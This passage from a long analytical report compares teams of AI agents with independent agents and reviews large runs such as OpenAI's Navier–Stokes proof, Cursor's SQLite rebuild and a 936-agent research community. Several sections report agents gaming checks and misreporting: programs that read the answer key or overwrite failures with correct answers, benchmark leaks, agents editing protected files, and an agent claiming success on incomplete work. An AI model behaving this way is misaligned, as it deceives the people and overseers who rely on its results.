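There were also very few large teams. Wang and colleagues ran two teams of 100 on each task and obtained only one score on the graphics task, where a single run used 140 processors for 12 hours. Even teams of ten had only 10 or 11 runs per task, so the "best of ten teams" is roughly the highest score in the whole sample, and one lucky team could change it considerably. The decline beyond 64 agents looks consistent, but it would take more runs to establish a general rule.

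### Fewer but better attempts

Ten teams give the verifier only ten results to choose from, while independent agents give it 100. Wang and colleagues use a simple statistical model to explain how the teams can still do better.

Suppose the score of one attempt, by either an agent or a team, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how much scores vary. The expected best score of *N* independent attempts is then μ + σ*a*(*N*), where *a*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

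To estimate *a*(*N*), look for the height *u* that only one draw in *N* exceeds. If Φ(*u*) is the probability of a draw below *u*, then

*N* × (1 − Φ(*u*)) = 1

Far above the mean, 1 − Φ(*u*) is close to e^(−*u*²/2) / (*u*√(2π)). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

*u*²/2 + ln *u* + ½ ln(2π) = ln *N*

When *N* is very large, the first term outweighs the other two on the left, so *u* ≈ √(2 ln *N*). A budget of *B* agents in teams of *k* gives *N* = *B*/*k* attempts, and the expected best result is

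*V* ≈ μₖ + σₖ √(2 ln(*B*/*k*))

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation for teams of that size. For one team of 100, *B*/*k* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the expected result is simply the team's mean. Independent agents get the most from the second term but start from the lowest mean. Medium-sized teams give up some attempts in return for a higher mean.

The approximation is poor for the numbers that matter here. For ten attempts the exact value of *a*(*N*) is 1.54, while the formula gives 2.15. For 100 attempts the values are 2.51 and 3.03. The network task shows how much difference this makes:

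| | 100 independent agents | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of one attempt (μ) | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Exact expected maximum, *a*(*N*) | 2.508 | 1.539 |
| Predicted best, exact | 81.7 | 92.1 |
| Predicted best, approximate formula | 87.9 | 97.2 |
| Measured best | 81.5 | 95.1 |

Independent agents gain 29.6 points from having many attempts, 16.5 more than the 13.1 that teams gain. But a team's mean score is 26.9 points higher than an independent agent's, so the teams still score 10.4 points higher after those gains.

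The model also helps interpret Anthropic's curves. Increasing independent attempts from 1 to 10 raises the expected best result by 1.54σ. Going from 10 to 100 adds 0.97σ, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73σ. These returns are weaker than logarithmic even though the agents do not communicate. A curve that rises mostly between one and ten agents therefore does not prove that coordination breaks down in larger groups, because repeated attempts alone would produce a similar shape.

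Wang and colleagues found that the model predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It fails when scores do not follow a bell curve. On the graphics task, for instance, the independent agents' scores clustered just below 12 runs per millisecond. A bell curve has no such ceiling, so the model predicted that some of the 100 agents would score much higher than any of them did. It predicted a gain of less than 1% for the teams, but the measured gain was 40%.

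### How much the communication adds

Teams have a higher mean score than single agents partly because a team's score is that of its best member. Ten agents would have a higher mean than one even if none of them ever opened the forum.

On the network task, the average score is 52.1 points for one agent, 69.1 for the best of ten independent agents, and 79.0 for a team of ten that communicates. The team scores 26.9 points more than the single agent, and about 17 of those points come from having ten tries and about 10 from communication.

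On the pollution task, which has no maximum score, the best of ten independent agents averaged 79.9, slightly more than the 76.5 of a communicating team of ten. But the best of ten teams scored 109.0, while the best of 100 independent agents scored 89.3. Sharing may make results more extreme, because the whole team follows a good lead or a bad one. When a verifier picks the best result from several teams, the teams that followed bad leads don't lower the score. On eight of the 12 tasks, a single team of ten had a higher average than the best of ten independent agents.

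The study's strongest evidence of a capability gain comes from the graphics task. Teams of ten averaged 13.1 runs per millisecond, while the best of 100 independent agents reached 11.8. Eight of the ten teams beat that figure. Each team member used at most 2.2 times as many tokens as an independent agent, so a team used no more tokens than about 22 independent agents. The hardware did not limit the independent agents to about 12 runs per millisecond, since one GPT‑5.6 Sol agent reached 20.2.

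On the network task, where Wang and colleagues tested it, giving one agent more time helped less than adding a second agent. One agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while a team of two averaged 57.4 after six hours, which is also 12 agent-hours. But the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6, so the second attempt explains the team's whole improvement, and communication between the agents added nothing.

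Teams also helped less with a stronger model. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams still did better at every budget on the pollution task and both graphics tasks, though on one of those their lead shrank to 2% at 100 agents. Three other tasks were ties, and on the security task independent agents led until both methods reached the maximum score. On the Lean proof, where using teams had given the smaller model by far its largest gain, independent agents were about one point ahead at every budget. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that groups help less when a single agent already does well. It also means that one agent running the next model may be able to do part of what a team does today.

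### Why a manager made the teams worse

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with an orchestrator that directed the other nine agents. On the pollution, network and graphics tasks, these managed teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while flat teams averaged 76.5.

The researchers blame the time workers spent waiting for the orchestrator. Independent agents never had to wait for anyone, but workers did nothing until the orchestrator gave them an assignment, and a discovery could reach other workers only through it. On the pollution and network tasks, an agent could submit a new attempt every two minutes, so a worker could miss several attempts if the orchestrator was slow to reply.

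This result comes from one untrained manager on tasks where all the agents try to improve the same solution. Moonshot AI, by contrast, trains its orchestrator and uses tasks that divide into separate searches. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that assigns responsibility for parts of a programming task, sets conditions that each part must meet, and has agents review work before they pass it on. On LongCLI-Bench, a test of long command-line programming tasks, the system raised the success rates of three different models by 10.0, 12.5 and 15.0 percentage points.

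Those figures are averages of two runs compared with baseline agents, so they do not separate the effect of the structure from that of extra computation. With one model, MiniMax-M3, agents using the structure completed many more of the required changes than the baseline agents but also broke slightly more existing functions, because they edited protected files more often. Still, assigned responsibilities can evidently accompany better results when a program has parts that must fit together.

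### A cheap team or an expensive agent

Extra agents cost money that a developer could spend on a better model. Wang and colleagues estimate that a Qwen agent costs about $18 for a 12-hour run, so a team of ten costs about $180. That is roughly the price of one or two GPT‑5.6 Sol agents.

On four of the eight tasks compared, Qwen teams did better than five Sol agents for the same money. On the Lean proof, eight teams reached 52.0 and five Sol agents 47.9. On the network task, three teams reached 86.9 and five Sol agents 84.6, although a single Sol agent scored 83.0, more than Qwen could reach for that agent's price. Sol's scores vary little on such tasks, so running it again adds little, while the best Qwen score keeps rising as more teams run.

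The number of wins depends on the prices used. Charging for Qwen by the token instead of by processor time gives it six wins out of eight. The researchers priced Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, below OpenAI's launch prices. They did not compare Qwen teams with Sol teams, so the result shows that teams of cheap agents can compete with a single expensive agent, but not whether a developer who can afford Sol should run it in teams.

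### How far the gains depend on a verifier

In these experiments, a verifier can pick the best result at the end and also show agents, while they work, which of their teammates' ideas are worth adopting.

Park and colleagues found no benefit from communication on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks where agents often lack a reliable score as they work. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded on 52.5% of the tasks, and a team of two succeeded on 60.7%. When two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4%. In one task, agents must set up a mailing list. The test they can run checks whether people can subscribe, but the final grader also checks whether announcements arrive and whether people can unsubscribe. An agent can therefore report success and lead its partner to accept an incomplete solution.

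The comparison was small, with two runs for each team, and somewhat unfair to the teams. A team's two members had to produce one finished system together, while the independent agents produced two and the grader counted the better one. So poor feedback is a plausible reason for the result, but not the only one.

Wang and colleagues' tasks allow another rough check. On ten of the twelve, agents could test their attempts with a scorer as they worked. On the other two, both in machine-learning research, the official score came only at the deadline, though agents could run their own tests. With 100 agents, the teams' gains on those two tasks were 9% and −2%, compared with a median of about 17% on the other ten. Two tasks are too few to prove anything, but the difference is in the direction Park and colleagues would expect.

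The capability gains in both studies came from tasks where lone agents got stuck but a team could use scores to build on each member's progress, most clearly LP85 and the graphics task. When agents working alone or in small groups keep improving, as the groups of 10 and 30 did with Opus 5.5, a larger group mainly saves time, and it can at most save time when they already reach the top score.

Many tasks offer only part of the feedback that teams seem to need. In the doctor's search for vitamin D trials, a registry can confirm the trials agents find but cannot reveal the ones they missed. If she used ten teams, she could still merge their lists, because every correct find is useful, even if it comes from the worst team. Ten diagnoses or ten bridge designs are harder to combine, so somebody would have to judge which one is best.

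## Large runs reported by their developers

The largest single team in the experiments so far had 100 agents. Evidence about bigger groups comes almost entirely from the companies that ran them, which usually describe one successful project. Outsiders can confirm the result if the company publishes the proof, program or laboratory data, but they rarely have a run with fewer agents to compare it with.

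Companies also choose which projects to announce. If a company tries ten hard problems and reports only the one its agents solved, readers learn that a group of agents can solve such a problem, but not how often it succeeds. People often make decisions during a run, such as dropping one problem or passing a promising idea from one group to another. So for each of these projects, it matters what people contributed, who checked the result, and whether anyone tried the same job with a single agent.

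### How OpenAI's agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one can be written as

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible. The open problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit within a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

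OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28, 2026. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their group.

The official statement of the problem has four versions. Under versions A and B, smooth flows without an outside force always stay smooth, while under C and D, a flow can break down even if the force on it is smooth. The researchers suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so that some looked for a proof and others for a counterexample.

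One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without the viscosity term νΔ*u*. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that a fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

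The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group, and wrote these into new prompts for the others. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. The group that found the proof had received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, 88 hours after the researchers launched the first agents.

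The agents proved versions C and D. The difficulty becomes clearer if one rearranges the equation to give the force:

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − νΔ*u*

This formula gives the force needed to produce a chosen flow, even one whose speed becomes infinite. For such a flow, the force usually becomes infinite too, which the problem does not allow. The agents needed a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

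Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. It speeds up as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. Energy depends on the volume of moving fluid and the square of its speed, so if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the energy halves.

The solution settles the prize problem as the Clay Institute posed it. Because it uses an outside force, it leaves versions A and B open, so a viscous fluid without such a force might still stay smooth forever.

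### Who has checked the proof

GPT‑6 Astra, an OpenAI model less capable than the one that found the proof, translated the proof into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours. OpenAI published the Lean version alongside a written paper.

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, considers this step revolutionary in itself. He assumes that a page of a research article takes 20 times as much effort to formalise as a page of an undergraduate textbook, and estimates that the 166-page paper would take 132,800 person-hours, which implies 40 hours per textbook page. His estimate is almost four orders of magnitude more than 17 hours. However, this ratio compares human labour with elapsed time, and OpenAI has not said how many agents worked in parallel. The ratio also does not show how much a single Astra agent would have managed.

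The Lean check removes the usual worry that a long machine-written proof contains a faulty step. People still have to confirm that the definitions and final statement in Lean match the problem mathematicians care about. Quanta Magazine reported on the day of the announcement that the check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, but said the result still had to hold up to further scrutiny. TechSpot reported that mathematicians outside OpenAI had yet to review the paper. The evidence for the proof is therefore strong, though most of it comes from OpenAI's own check, which others can repeat.

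### The dispute over credit

The rumour that started the project turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had shown that solutions to the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth outside force. Their work built on several years of research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI says it believed the two had also solved Navier–Stokes, so after finishing its own proof it contacted them and offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority. It then learned that their result was about the Euler equations with a force. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first, and points out that its own Euler result needs no force and that the proofs differ a good deal.

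Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the more serious possibility that OpenAI's model had learned something from the two mathematicians, who had used the company's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

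Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a wider problem of trust, since researchers may now hesitate to use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. The dispute also affects what we can conclude from the run about groups of agents, because the agents had less to discover if the model had learned part of the approach in training. Outsiders cannot check whether it had without access to the training data.

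### How much the size of the group mattered

Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens and sent 4.9 million messages. The work on Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens and 2.7 million of the messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents probably never read most of what the others wrote.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT‑6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

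A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without stopping would need about 41 years to produce the run's 130 billion tokens. But many of those tokens must have gone into failed approaches and repeated work, so we can't infer from this how long one agent would have needed to find the proof.

Noam Brown thinks that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. Understanding AI reports that he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

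Brown has spent years on multi-agent research, so he had no obvious reason to understate its contribution. The Euler result also supports him, because nearly 100 agents solved a major problem in about 5,000 agent-hours. But the 10% figure is hard to interpret. If the new model would have failed alone, and an older model would have failed even in a group of 10,000, then the new model and the group were both necessary, and their contributions can't be divided into percentages.

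Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant that one copy of the model would have found the proof eventually, and that the group only found it sooner. That is plausible, but no experiment supports it. During the same four days, the agents also received the Euler solution, a better version of the model and a digest of other groups' ideas, any of which might have mattered more than the number of agents.

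A rerun with 1,000 agents and a tenth of the tokens would cost about $650,000 at Astra's public price. One failure could be bad luck, so OpenAI would need to run it several times, using the same model versions and giving the agents no access to the published proof. A second useful test would keep all 10,000 agents but stop them from exchanging messages.

The agents used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI announced no further Millennium solution in that post. But the researchers took agents off those problems partway through, so the run was not a fair test of whether the agents could solve them.

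### A mouse brain divided among two thousand agents

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research reported a project that did include a comparison with a single agent. They used GPT‑Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences, to interpret an atlas of about 8 million mouse brain cells. The atlas records how different kinds of cell change when researchers disrupt a particular gene.

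The work divides naturally by gene. Each agent took one disrupted gene, examined how the cells responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The researchers then merged the reports into what they call a reasoning atlas, which links genes, changes in cells and earlier findings. *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that nearly 2,000 agents took part and that the analysis and merging took 32 minutes.

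The agents found some leads that biologists could follow up. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes one involving DCTN1, a gene associated with a rare disease that can cause symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting it made the genes that produce cholesterol more active. An agent connected this with earlier research in which cells that could not move cholesterol around properly made more of it. Another lead involves Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that work together to regulate cell growth. Disrupting Tsc1 had different effects from disrupting Tsc2 on certain neurons in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement.

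According to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), biologists compared 20 pairs of reports, each with one from the group and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the group's report in 75% of their verdicts and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the remaining 8.3% ties. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of verdicts out of 20, so more than one expert must have judged at least some pairs. If each pair received three verdicts, 45 would have favored the group and 10 the single agent, with 5 ties. That would be a clear preference, although three opinions about the same pair are not independent evidence.

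The experts rated the reports on novelty, supporting evidence, confidence and how urgently they needed follow-up. IT之家 cautions that the experts' preference does not measure accuracy. A report can be novel and well referenced but still wrong about the biology, and nobody has yet tested the new explanations in a laboratory. The study is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

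On the largest workload, the group cited more than 700 scientific references and the single agent cited 11. The difference probably has more to do with how the job was set up than with cooperation, because the single agent had to cover all the genes at once, while each member of the group covered one. A fairer control would be one agent that took the genes in turn and cleared its context after each. If every gene took the full 32 minutes, this agent would finish 2,000 genes in about 44 days.

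Such an agent might well write equally good reports, since the agents in the group had little need to consult one another. In that case the group's advantage would be speed, with the work taking 32 minutes instead of six weeks. The developers compare the group with people, who they estimate would need months to a year to review the material one gene at a time. IT之家 points out that no human team did the work for comparison.

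### Cursor's browser

The programming company Cursor used agents for a job that is much harder to divide, building a new web browser. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that hundreds of agents working at the same time wrote more than a million lines of code for it. Some agents planned the work, others carried it out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

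Outside programmers were initially unimpressed. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) criticizes Cursor for providing no version known to work, no build instructions and no demonstration that others could repeat. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter, nindalf, disputed the claim that the agents had built the browser from scratch. The browser's listed dependencies included html5ever and cssparser, which people had written for Servo, an existing browser project, and rquickjs, which runs JavaScript.

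Willison later managed to compile and run the browser, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Lin now says the browser succeeded as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

The nearest thing to a single-agent control came from an outside programmer known as embedding-shapes, who set out to build a browser with one Codex agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that after three days they had 20,000 lines of code that displayed web pages. The code used no outside Rust packages, though it relied on the operating system to draw images and text. Willison puts Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines, or 80 times as many.

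One person and one agent built a basic browser in three days, so the existence of Cursor's browser is no evidence that the job needed hundreds of agents. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the person directed the agent throughout and nobody has compared the two browsers feature by feature.

### Rebuilding a database

Cursor's next project was easier to judge. Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes the task, which was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents received SQLite's 835-page manual but had no access to its source code, its tests, a working copy of the program or the internet.

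Cursor graded the result with a test suite that the agents did not know about, made up of millions of database queries with known answers. Its staff also read the code and the record of each run to look for cheating. The agents did not have access to SQLite's source code during the run, but it has been public for many years, so the models may have seen much of it in training and could still have remembered it.

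Lin compared Cursor's old harness with a new one, using the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, groups using the new harness had answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, while groups using the old one had answered between 11% and 77%. Every group using the new harness later reached 100%.

The old harness failed because the agents got in one another's way. With Grok 4.5 as the model, they saved about 68,000 changes to the code in roughly two hours, 70 times as fast as under the new harness. But those changes produced more than 70,000 conflicts, where two agents had altered the same file in incompatible ways. One file, which 1,173 agents had edited, had 7,771 conflicts. The agents also divided the code into 54 packages, three of which did the same job of handling SQL, the language of database queries. Cursor stopped the run early.

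Most of the fixes resemble rules in a well-run office. A planner now has to make design decisions itself and ensure that no question is decided separately in two parts of the project. Agents record their decisions in shared documents. When two workers change the same file, a neutral third agent merges the two versions. Workers can report a file that has grown too large, and the harness then blocks further changes until another agent has split it up.

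Other fixes deal with habits that the models seem to have learned from working with people. For example, agents were reluctant to touch the core of a program, even when it needed changing. The new harness lets an agent break other parts of the program on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. The agents whose code stops working find the comment and adapt. Agents also pass on experience through a folder called the Field Guide. They decide what goes into it, within a length limit, and every new agent sees its index when it starts.

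Under the new harness, the Grok agents had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours, and no file had more than 47. The finished programs were also shorter. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both harnesses eventually passed every test, but the old one produced 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, while the new one produced 9,908.

This is useful evidence that the rules of cooperation can matter as much as the models. It is limited, because Cursor reports only one run with each harness for each choice of models. Cursor also changed many rules at once, so we can't tell which of them helped. Lin suspects that several independent kinds of review contributed a lot, but he did not test the harness without them.

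Lin compared two ways of running a group and reports no graded run by a single agent. He tried Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", but graded those runs only informally and draws no conclusion about their quality. By "on their own" he probably means that one model filled every role, rather than that one agent did all the work, because he describes the code from the Opus run as the swarm's output.

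Lin believes that groups do well on such projects mainly because they use context efficiently, and less because they work in parallel. An agent building a whole database has to remember the overall plan while it works on a small detail, and over a long run it tends to forget one or the other. Cursor's groups always assign planning and coding to separate agents. If he is right, a group would be more capable than a single agent on very long projects. Having one agent alternate between planning and coding, with a fresh context for each, would directly test his idea.

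The cheapest mix, with Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as the workers, cost $1,339, while a group made entirely of GPT‑5.5 agents cost $10,565. The workers cost $411 in the first group and $9,373 in the second, which accounts for 97% of the difference. All the new groups eventually passed every test, so the more expensive workers brought no visible benefit on this task.

That seems to conflict with the experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which weak workers held back a strong orchestrator. The results may differ because Cursor's planners turned the manual into detailed instructions, while the workers in the web search had to find facts that the orchestrator did not know. A cheaper planner also does not always make the whole run cheaper. Planning with Fable 5 cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but the workers used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost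 considerably more.

### Teams of AI scientists

Two smaller systems have gone further than the mouse-brain project by testing their ideas in the laboratory. One is Google's AI co-scientist, which its developers described in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in May 2026. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. One agent then proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, and others improve the best ones or group similar ideas.

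A ranking agent chooses between hypotheses by holding a tournament. It compares them in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate, and updates their ratings with the Elo system used in chess. If hypothesis A has a rating *d* points higher than hypothesis B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. The ratings give the agents a score to improve on when no experiment is available, but that score reflects a language model's judgement, so a hypothesis can rank at the top because it sounds convincing.

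The laboratory results are therefore more informative. The system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists selected some of them for testing, and several inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. The system also proposed targets for treating liver scarring, and some drugs aimed at them showed promise in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Both results are early and a long way from a treatment for patients.

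In the best-known test, the system proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had already found the same explanation in experiments it had not yet published. However, the agents could draw on the team's earlier published work on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses.

Google had experts compare the co-scientist's answers to 11 research goals with those of single models such as OpenAI's o1, and the experts generally preferred the co-scientist's. But the single models did not have the same amount of computation, and the laboratory experiments tested only the co-scientist's ideas. These results therefore cannot separate the benefit of using several agents from the benefit of thinking for longer.

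The Virtual Lab, built by researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, is organised like a research group. One agent acts as the principal investigator and chooses the other members, such as an immunologist and a specialist in machine learning, and another acts as a critic. All of them run on GPT‑4o. They hold team and individual meetings, for which a human researcher sets the agenda and gives occasional advice. In the published project, the human wrote about 1% of the words in these discussions.

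The task was to design nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, that would attach to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies. They chose to use a language model trained on proteins, AlphaFold-Multimer to predict how molecules fit together, and Rosetta to estimate how strongly they bind. They produced 92 designs, 23 from each original nanobody.

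People then made and tested the designs in the laboratory. Cells could produce more than 90% of them in soluble form, and two bound better to a recent variant while still binding to the original virus. These tests are a stricter check than an expert's opinion because binding can be measured directly. But they don't show whether the team produced better designs than a single GPT‑4o agent would have, because the laboratory tested no designs from such an agent. A single agent might have chosen the same three programs, since all were already well known to specialists.

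## Observations of agents organising their own work

In the Virtual Lab a person set the agenda for the agents' meetings, and at Cursor engineers wrote the rules for merging code. In other projects, people have supplied only an environment and a broad aim, and the agents have decided how to organise themselves. These projects rarely compare the group with a single agent, but they can reveal roles and habits that no experimenter thought to test for.

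### A research community of 936 agents

The largest such project ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, an open platform for discussing preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in *A Society of AI Scientists*, also a preprint. Maier (2026) reports in a summary, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, that 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, exchanged about 9,500 messages and created 229 chat rooms. Some press accounts round the number of agents up to a thousand. Each agent typically led one study. The project started with one laboratory, grew to five, and reached 35 only in its last stage.

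People chose the research topics, the hardware and the budgets, but they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* points out that the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff intervened, and that nobody has fully verified these reports.

Within those limits, the agents picked hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and criticised one another's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for others to rerun the work cheaply. The agents published their code, their data, and a ledger that links 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

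### Corrections and null results

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publishing. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of posting a result. Times Higher Education quotes one agent that headed its message "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" and said such a correction should not "sit unshared". Human scientists have strong reasons to delay such an announcement because they could lose a publication or a job, while an agent that will lead one study and then stop has little to lose.

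The agents also published many null results, meaning that the experiment did not find the expected effect. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Maier counts this among the habits that appeared without anyone imposing them. But he also writes that other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. So the incentives probably mattered, as they did in the experiment where small rewards led agents to share information.

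Null results are easy to misinterpret. Suppose a new training method raises a model's accuracy by 3 points, with a margin of error of 5 points either way. The true effect could be zero or as much as 8 points, so the experiment does not show that the method is useless. Of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% wrongly presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

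### A journal that ran the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, referees and editor. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than 4 cents each.

Most of its referees read only the text of a paper, and they were poor at telling sound work from flawed work. They caught a known flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half the papers submitted had such a flaw, a paper these referees objected to would have a 52% chance of being flawed.

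Running the code worked much better. While refereeing was paused because the referees' computing credit had run out, the editor read the code of three queued papers. Within 15 minutes it found that one program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

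This is the clearest case in the project of agents doing better because they were in a community. The agent that withdrew its paper could have found the leak earlier, but it looked only after the editor's warning. A single agent with a standing instruction to check its code for leaks might also have found the problem, so the case does not show that being in a community made the agent more capable.

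A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The text-only referees could therefore distinguish serious criticisms from minor ones to some extent, but they were better at suggesting what to test than at deciding which papers to trust.

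Other agents audited published studies by recomputing the main findings from saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This suggests that the arithmetic was correct, but this kind of audit would not reveal whether a study's program had overwritten its failures before saving the output.

Without such checks, a group can overlook something basic. AI Digest's *Research Robots* describes six agents that had to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The agents ran different models and had their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. In 30 hours over two weeks, they recruited 39 participants but forgot to include the experimental condition, the treatment whose effect they were supposed to measure.

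### How good the studies were

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the papers without the authors' names and gave marks out of ten. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* lists these averages:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
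|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The two-point lead on rigour may not reflect more rigorous work, because the judges read only text. A paper that describes its checks in detail will look rigorous whether or not the code does what the paper claims. The project's own results also give reason to distrust such judges. Ahmad and colleagues report that all 21 text-only judging set-ups they examined failed a simple check using text with scrambled words.

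Outside evidence also indicates that AI judges differ from experts. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that automated judges agreed only weakly with 6,749 scientists who rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Because the scientists rated ideas rather than finished studies, the result bears more directly on the marks for novelty than on those for rigour.

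The judges preferred the human papers on novelty and significance, whereas a simple liking for text written by AI should have led them to favour the agents on every criterion. If they did have that bias, the real gap in novelty is larger than 0.4 points.

The agents' overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that interaction among agents "was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour". A good procedure might have helped just as much if the agents had never exchanged messages, but nobody tested this.

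### Few new ideas

The gap in originality looks much wider in a separate comparison. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies on this subject with 166 human papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, while 20% of the agents' studies did. Times Higher Education gives the human figure as 89% and applies the comparison to the whole project, but according to Maier it covers only continual learning.

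The human papers also had an advantage, because conferences select for new ideas and nobody had selected the agents' studies. A fairer comparison would use all human preprints on continual learning, including those that conferences rejected. Still, selection probably can't explain the whole difference. Of the human papers, 76% proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves, without going on to propose a solution.

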